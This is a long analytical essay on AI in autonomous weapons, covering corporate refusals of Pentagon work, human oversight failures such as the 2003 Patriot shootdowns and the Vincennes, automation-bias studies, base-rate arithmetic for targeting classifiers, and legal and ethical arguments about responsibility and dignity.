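Google had refused military work before, on different terms. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew its contract. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

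Maven helped analysts read images and did not attack anything, so Google refused more than Anthropic later did. But Google left the project altogether, which even Thayer would allow, whereas Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier with two restrictions. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and it became one of the American military's main targeting systems. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

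Anthropic's rivals were quicker to accept the Pentagon's terms in 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" for classified work in February. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. That agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI published a clause saying its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause adds little to existing rules, and it would forbid less if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

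OpenAI relied more on a technical limit. Its models would run only in the cloud, so a drone that had lost its radio link could not use them. That is a real obstacle to putting the model inside the drone, but a model in the cloud could still assign targets to a whole force of drones before they lose contact. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to regulate that kind of software as a weapon. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei, who had just lost his customer to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in its deal as "safety theater".

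### What one refusal can achieve

In the summer of 2025, the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each held a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. All four would have to refuse for this technology to stay out of autonomous weapons. If each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all four would refuse is one in sixteen.

A refusal by one company could do some harm. If Claude is the most reliable model available and the Pentagon builds the weapon anyway, it will use a less reliable model, and more of the wrong people may die. If a rival's model is just as good, the refusal may delay the weapon but will change nothing else on the battlefield. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. A delay of that length could matter only if a legislature used it to write a rule.

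Companies do not decide independently, however. Many of the engineers who build these models could work for any of the four companies. Google's employees changed its policy in 2018, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If enough engineers refused to work on such weapons, a rival would find it harder to take Anthropic's place.

The refusal also gave outsiders evidence about the technology. A manufacturer that warns that its own product is unfit for a profitable use is more believable than one that praises it, particularly if the warning is expensive. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told Lin's court that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". However, a reputation for caution may have won it other customers. On 19 November it raised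 $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq exchange, the largest sum any company had raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small drone maker whose only customer is the army could not afford a similar refusal.

Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar penalties. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government may now be able to use the 2018 law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its military needs. If the ruling stands, a company that doubts its model is ready for weapons has good reason to keep quiet or sign a clause like OpenAI's.

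Congress could remove that penalty by passing a law that sets the same limit for every supplier. The Pentagon could hardly object that a vendor had imposed the limit, and Anthropic would no longer lose business to competitors for keeping to it. The two sides would still have to argue about what the limit should be.

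## Does a person in the loop control the outcome?

Requiring a person to approve each attack is probably the limit with the widest public support. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But approval limits a weapon only if the person approving can recognise a mistake and stop the attack in time. Psychologists have studied people in similar positions for decades, at first mostly in factories and cockpits.

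### What automation leaves for people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Bainbridge argued that designers often see operators as unreliable and want to replace them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automatic control fails. This is the hardest part of the job, and the operators no longer get the everyday practice that would prepare them for it.

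An experienced operator can bring a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and will have to take over only when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time for that.

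Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious point for weapons is that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person can't redo the work in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

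Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and it applies better to some weapons than to others. A drone pilot who confirms targets all day gets plenty of practice, but an air-defence crew is much more like her plant operator, because it may wait weeks and then have a minute to act. In 2004 an American general, Michael Vane, asked Army researchers how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked because Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft the year before.

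### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after firing Patriots at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, argued for caution in 1992 but, by his own account, without success.

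On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles while a British Tornado descended towards its base nearby. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

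The ministry's wording suggests that a person authorised the shot, and its board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. But the soldiers had almost nothing to check the software's label against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training taught them to fire early and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if they had waited. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real.

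Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot. Patriot units kept their software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But because the software was in automatic mode, a launcher fired once it was ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

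US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that each site's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered two launches. Central Command may have been describing the effect of the officer's order rather than its wording, but the public accounts do not make this clear. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

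Hawley's account is that the officer was in the loop but did not realise that the order would fire a missile. According to Central Command, three groups of people checked one another and all got it wrong. Hawley counts eleven ballistic-missile engagements by Patriot in the invasion, two of which involved these two aircraft.

### When the crew misread good data

People can also go wrong by trusting the machine too little. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, and his missiles killed all 290 people on board.

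Data that Navy investigators recovered from the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, although operators had reported a descent and a military code. Aegis had recorded the height and the code correctly, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore slightly overstate the system's role in *What is Human in Judgment?* when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Still, a crew that had relied on those data would not have mistaken the airliner for a diving fighter.

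Supporters of autonomy can reasonably use this case to argue that frightened people are sometimes the weakest part of a weapon system. But an automatic mode would have spared the airliner only if someone had programmed it to consider the plane's climb and civilian code before firing. The ship's large displays also made the crew's mistake easier because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to such accidents. He also cites the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

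A more recent case shows that people may be slow to stop an attack even when they have the power to. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected safely. The Navy had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The officer on watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

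### How often do people follow bad advice?

Experiments can measure how common these mistakes are, which accidents do not show because nobody investigates the times when a crew handled a warning correctly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds they played ten harder ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds an adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

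Participants switched 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The researchers estimated that the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

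The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, because switching to the AI's answer is not a mistake when the AI is right. The participants were also poor at the task, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have given 50.

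Kahn and her co-authors later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are about half as high because they also count rounds with correct advice. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians made almost no distinction.

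This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the comparison group, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also answering a 12-minute survey for extra course credit, which did not test how they would perform under fire or after reviewing 200 targets in a day.

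The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a serious problem if the advice was a warning not to fire, but that figure is doubtful. The researchers counted 516 rounds with correct advice, close to the roughly 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of advice). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so a cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice.

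### The reviewer's arithmetic

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 per cent of them are wrong, and human reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewers reject 30 wrong recommendations and approve the other 70, which make up 7 per cent of all recommendations. If they also approve all 900 correct ones, the army attacks 970 targets, about 7.2 per cent of them by mistake. In general, if e is the software's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the share of recommendations that are wrong but still approved is e(1 − c).

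Reviewers can get worse at catching errors when the software improves. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review of research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the software's error rate drops to 2 per cent and the reviewers, who now trust it, catch only 10 per cent of its errors. Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are then wrong and 18 of those pass. That is much better than 70, but the reviewers now stop only two errors instead of 30. Almost all the safety now comes from the software, so an army would be wrong to call its reviewers the main safeguard.

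Mistaken attacks can also multiply even when the error rate is low. In exercises before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven Smart System needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an army uses such a saving in staff to attack more targets, and its software makes 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, then at a 7 per cent error rate 700 mistakes get through rather than 70.

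The best-known report of such a process, which is disputed, appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. It cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Some of them said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. That check would miss the most likely error, a male civilian wrongly marked as a militant.

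The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that reviews took seconds was probably wrong, based on a later investigation by The Washington Post. They attribute the military's use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Neither the officers nor the military has published records of how long the reviews took. If commanders did accept a low level of confidence, longer reviews might have changed little, because a reviewer could follow the rules carefully and still approve many doubtful targets.

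Even less is public about AI's role in a strike that hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab during the 2026 war, killing an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but the Bloomberg article that NDTV published in June reports no finding that AI played a part. American forces reportedly used Maven extensively in that war, but this does not establish that Maven selected the school or that a reviewer relied on it.

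### What a reviewer needs

Jungherr and colleagues point out that a person who understands a weapon and answers for it must also be able to monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. This depends partly on staffing. An officer who needs five minutes to examine a target can handle 12 an hour. If the software recommends 60 an hour, the army needs five officers, or one officer has only a minute for each target. Control therefore requires a cap on recommendations per officer, even though this gives up some of the speed the army wanted from the software.

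More time helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to look at. Suppose a command centre thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a track is a missile, and that a battery is five times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there is not. One report raises the chance to 36 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to 74 per cent. But if interference that causes a false report from one battery also causes one from the other, the second report adds nothing and the chance remains 36 per cent. The operators who destroyed the F/A-18 grew more confident with each report, and may have mistakenly treated the reports as independent.

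The additional source can also be software. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a proposed target against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a human to review. This would add more AI to targeting but could still strengthen human control if the map did not come from the same data as the recommendation.

A reviewer must also be free to refuse. Suppose an officer's career suffers a loss of R for refusing a genuine target and A for approving a wrong one, and let q be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Refusing is better for the officer's career only if qA > (1 − q)R, or q > R/(A + R). If the penalties are equal, the officer will refuse when the target is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for refusing a genuine target is three times as large as the penalty for approving a wrong one, the officer will approve anything with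 a better than one-in-four chance of being right. An army that wants its officers to refuse once the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent has to penalise a wrongful approval nine times as heavily as the refusal of a genuine target, or stop punishing honest refusals. Most officers do not think only of their careers, but the penalties still bias their decisions.

Training is the remedy armies turn to most readily, and the cadets' results give some reason to try it. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained and had learned to trust the system. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge wanted operators to run the process by hand briefly each shift, or to practise regularly on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems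 might need the most training because their operators get the least practice. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

An army can also measure how good its reviewers are by hiding 100 wrong recommendations among the correct ones in an exercise and counting how many they catch. Doing this in live operations is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if its failures are artificially frequent. Without such a test, an army does not know its value of c and cannot say how much safety its reviewers add.

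### Limits set in advance

Supporters of autonomy reply that people can control a weapon better by limiting it beforehand than by approving its final action. The Tornado inquiry supports this argument. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing codes, the aircraft's route and its faulty transponder. All of them were in place before the crew's minute to decide began. Officers with days to think could have narrowed the criteria to Iraqi missiles or routed returning aircraft around the batteries, and either change might have saved the airmen whatever the crew did.

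Limits on area can have a large effect too. Suppose a drone is searching 100 square kilometres for a missile launcher, 200 civilian trucks are driving there, and the software would mistake one truck in 100 for the launcher. On average, the area contains two false targets. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors reduces that average to 1.4. If the trucks are evenly spread, a commander who cuts the area to 10 square kilometres reduces it to 0.2 without any reviewer. A time limit also helps, because fewer new trucks can drive in. So does limiting the software to targets that transmit a particular radar signal, because no truck transmits it.

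These limits let some moving targets escape. A launcher that starts at the centre of a 10-square-kilometre circle and drives at 60 kilometres an hour will leave it in under two minutes, so commanders chasing a launcher will want to loosen the limits.

People can also set the limits badly. Patriot's classification criteria were a limit that people set in advance, with plenty of time, and they were too broad. A commander also cannot foresee everything that will happen after launch. A bus may turn into the area, or the soldiers under attack may surrender. A person with a working video link and enough time could see that and call off the attack, so a final human check can still be useful when limits are set in advance.

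Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle very fast failures in a plant. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built. The same test would rule out a weapon wherever people will not have time to judge its targets and cannot limit it tightly enough beforehand.

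## Should a machine be allowed to decide to kill?

Many people would object to letting a weapon choose whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned of unlawful killings, weaker accountability and damage to human dignity. Campaigners often merge these objections, but better technology could answer much of the one about unlawful killing and part of the one about accountability, and would do little to answer the one about dignity.

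### What makes an attack lawful

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest statement of an attacker's duties under international humanitarian law (IHL). The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept that the basic rules on attacks bind every state as customary law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises these rules as requiring an attacker to tell military targets from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions.

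Telling targets from civilians, which lawyers call *distinction*, depends on what people are doing as well as on who they are. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer who plants a mine at dawn is a lawful target while he is planting it but, on the usual reading, not at home that afternoon. A soldier gains protection if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. If the attacker is unsure whether someone is a civilian, the treaty requires him to treat that person as one.

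*Proportionality* limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker expects. A programmer could write this rule as "stop the attack if H > kA", where H is the harm and A the advantage, but no treaty gives a value for k or a unit for comparing dead civilians with a destroyed bridge.

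The military value of a target and the civilian harm from attacking it can also change. A bridge matters most in the hour before an enemy column crosses it, and perhaps not at all once the column has taken another road. Attacking it would harm more civilians if a bus stopped on it. Software can count the people near the bridge, and armies already use programs to estimate how many a bomb would kill. But the bridge's value depends on the commander's plan, and a weapon that has lost contact with headquarters can't receive changes to that plan. The commander could set a limit before launch, such as no attack if more than two civilians are within range of the blast, but that limit would reflect the bridge's value at launch.

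*Precaution*, under article 57, means checking the target, choosing the weapon and method that will harm civilians least, and warning them if circumstances permit. It also means calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but it is in the air for perhaps a minute. A drone that flies for 48 minutes before it finds a target leaves much more time for the situation to change. Either people must be able to call off its attack during the flight, or its sensors must detect whatever would have made a person stop.

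*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who points out that IHL addresses only human beings. A weapon therefore can't obey or break these rules, and the legal question is whether the people who send it can expect its attacks to be lawful. Article 36 requires states to review the legality of each new weapon, and the result may depend heavily on where they plan to use it.

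### Why a 95 per cent accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose a drone watches 10,000 people, of whom 1 per cent, or 100, are combatants. Its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of combatants and 95 per cent of civilians. It therefore flags 95 combatants, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 civilians, or 495 people. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 people it flags are combatants. An army that attacked everyone the software flagged would hit more than five civilians for each combatant, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call the software 95 per cent accurate.

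If p is the share of combatants among the people observed and a is the accuracy on both groups, the share of flagged people who are combatants is:

ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

The share of real targets among the objects the software examines, p, depends on the surroundings. Suppose equally accurate software looks for enemy tanks in an empty desert, where they make up 90 per cent of the large vehicles. Then 99.4 per cent of the vehicles it flags are enemy tanks. If it looks for warships in a stretch of sea where half the vessels are warships, 95 per cent of the vessels it flags are warships. In a shipping lane with two warships among 100 vessels, only 28 per cent of the vessels it flags are warships.

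In practice, the software would probably also be more accurate in the desert, because few civilian vehicles look much like a tank. To reach 95 per cent in the town, it could misclassify no more than about one civilian in 2,000, a hundred times better than one in 20. Developers may achieve that for a task like spotting rifles, but a picture of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a soldier, a policeman or a shepherd guarding his flock.

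The same software might therefore be lawful to use in the desert and unlawful in the town. This supports an argument by the American law professor Michael Schmitt. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) criticised a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity*, for blurring the difference between weapons that the law forbids altogether and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if nobody can direct it at a military target in any setting, which is not true of a drone that hunts tanks in a desert.

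So the compliance objection is a good argument for limiting where a weapon may search and what it may search for, but not for banning every autonomous weapon. The objection will also weaken as software improves, though more slowly for proportionality than for distinction, because proportionality depends on the commander's current plan, which better cameras cannot detect.

### Sparrow's question

In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who would answer for a crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

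Sparrow starts from the principle that an army may fight only in ways that allow someone to be fairly held responsible for the deaths. He writes that an army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead deserve to know who decided and why. He then asks who is responsible when a machine decides to kill.

The programmer is at fault if the design was careless. But the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmer could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmer for these would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

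The commander who sends the weapon also accepts a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells may miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander's order determines what it does. He argues that at some point it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choice.

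The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, which Sparrow takes to mean making it suffer in a way that others could sympathize with. No existing machine is close to being able to suffer like that. One that could would have the moral standing of a soldier, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

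He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who is held responsible for something he did not control. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the most fully developed version of the objection that there would be nobody to punish.

### Can the commander or the state answer for it?

Schmitt and others reply that a person still decides whether to use the weapon, and under what conditions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this reply to Sparrow's example, arguing that the commander met the usual conditions for blame because the commander controlled whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. This argument works well for the kinds of error that the weapon's tests revealed, but less well for the surrendering column, because a commander who accepts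 that a drone may confuse a truck with a missile launcher has not accepted that it may decide to kill prisoners.

Sparrow compares his machines to child soldiers, who can make choices but are not fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. Someone who gives a weapon to an agent that can't be trusted with it is responsible for what follows, and Simpson and Müller see no reason to excuse a general who does this with a robot.

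They do think that some deaths could be nobody's fault. An engineer designs a bridge to survive any flood likely to occur within a century. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths, provided the engineer was right not to spend more on making it stronger. Likewise, a robot might be as reliable as anyone could reasonably demand and still attack one civilian for every 100 combatants.

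They would permit this only if the robot exposes civilians on the enemy's side to less risk than human soldiers would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. Reducing total deaths is not enough. They discuss a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1-in-500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but only by putting a minority in greater danger than before. An army would do the same if it protected its own soldiers by exposing enemy civilians to more risk.

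Their condition requires more than a lower average risk or error rate. A robot might lower the average risk but raise it for farmers, because its software misclassifies their tools as weapons. An army could also launch so many more attacks that it hit more civilians in total, even with a lower error rate.

A state can be held responsible for some harms even when no individual can. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) treats trying individuals as only one way to hold armed forces to the law. An army is an organ of its state, so the state is responsible for its army's unlawful attacks, whichever machine the army used. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime. She calls such harms "war torts".

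### Which wrongs nobody answers for

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town to kill civilians clearly commits a war crime, just as he would if he used a rifle. Cases are harder when the people involved took risks, made small mistakes or did nothing wrong.

| What happened | Who can answer | What remains unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| A commander ran a serious risk of killing civilians but did not intend to | The state; the commander under some national laws | Often, any international crime |
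| Many designers, testers and officers each made a small mistake | The state | Personal guilt in proportion to the harm |
| A well-tested weapon made an error nobody could foresee | The state, if the law requires it to pay | Any blame |
| Somebody was at fault, but the records are secret | Nobody, in practice | Everything |

A commander who recklessly uses an autonomous weapon may escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. Prosecutors might try article 28 of the court's statute, which makes a commander liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates if he knew, or should have known, about them. But a weapon is not a subordinate and can't form the intent that makes a killing a crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a commander may get no warning before a weapon acting at machine speed does harm.

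Small mistakes by many people are an older problem. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) recounts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument that computers obscure responsibility because many people build them, people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the machine, and software owners avoid liability. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke hopes to solve this by sharing responsibility along the military chain of command. That may be fair, but institutions often blame whoever was closest to the accident. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

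Most of these gaps exist with ordinary weapons too. Autonomy probably widens them by moving decisions from a soldier at the scene to the many people who worked on the weapon years earlier. Better logs and more predictable software would help investigators, but the larger remedies are legal. A state could name an officer to answer for each launch, and it could pay compensation for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill. Neither would help much if the state kept the evidence secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a state could hold all the records needed to establish responsibility and disclose none of them to its own public.

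### Dignity and the right reasons

Suppose a state closed all these gaps and its weapons complied with the law better than soldiers do. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that letting them decide to kill might still be wrong. In his view, a human should decide whether another human dies. A machine processes its target as data and does not understand what it means to end a life, and a person facing it cannot appeal to it for mercy.

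The American philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a court convicting people by formula would wrong even the guilty, because a fair trial requires a person to weigh the case and be open to argument. He thinks the law of war likewise assumes human judgment before a killing, and that commanders have a duty not to hand that judgment to an automatic process.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two further arguments in 2015. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules that a machine could follow. The second is that a machine would lack the right reasons for killing even if it always chose the right target, because it has no motives, good or bad. To show that motives matter, they imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates, but who attacks only lawful targets. Most people think there is something wrong with what he does,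 although a decent soldier in his place would have killed the same people.

The claim about rules is weaker than it once was, because machine-learning software does not need anyone to write the rules down. The lack of a complete list no longer prevents engineers from building such a machine, though this does not show that its judgments are good.

Artillery is a harder test for the argument from dignity. A gun crew fires at map coordinates and may never see the people it kills, and nobody considers them one by one. If dignity requires that a person think about each victim, most shelling violates it. Heyns's supporters can answer that an officer decided to attack that place at that time, for a reason that concerned the people there. When a drone searches a district for anyone who matches a pattern, nobody has made such a decision about the person it finds.

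Most of the horror at mines seems to come from the harm they do to civilians, since they kill children and remain dangerous for decades. Mines may therefore give the argument little support, even though the person who lays them does not know who will die. Someone who lays an anti-tank mine in a fenced and guarded field does not know who it will kill either, but few people think the mine insults the tank crew's dignity.

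A frightened soldier who shoots at a movement in a doorway does not weigh the value of a life or act for good reasons. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary human who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Marta Bo disputed his article, and Heller replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). The best answer to Heller is probably that the soldier could have held back and others can reproach him for not doing so, whereas reproaching a drone is pointless. But that answer brings the argument back to responsibility.

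*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects both Sparrow's argument and that of Purves and his colleagues, and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. One defense of that view is that a machine without a mind makes no decisions but carries out those of the people who built and sent it, and their reasons are the ones that count.

Sparrow came to accept part of this. His article *Robots and Respect*, which he discussed in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016), argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. But he concedes that the strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is merely a tool, convention determines whether using it is disrespectful, as it does for how we treat the dead. He still favours a ban because conventions about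 respect can matter a great deal.

The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that target people by category, and it barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles. It also applies to some human decisions. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation to kill a stranger shows the stranger hardly more respect than the computer does. And if a machine halved the number of civilians killed, civilians' families would have good reason to prefer it, even if it lacked understanding. But someone who thinks that saving lives can't justify violating dignity would still object, however much the software improved.

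### Arkin's case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that it is possible to build robots that break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, though he does not claim they would be perfect.

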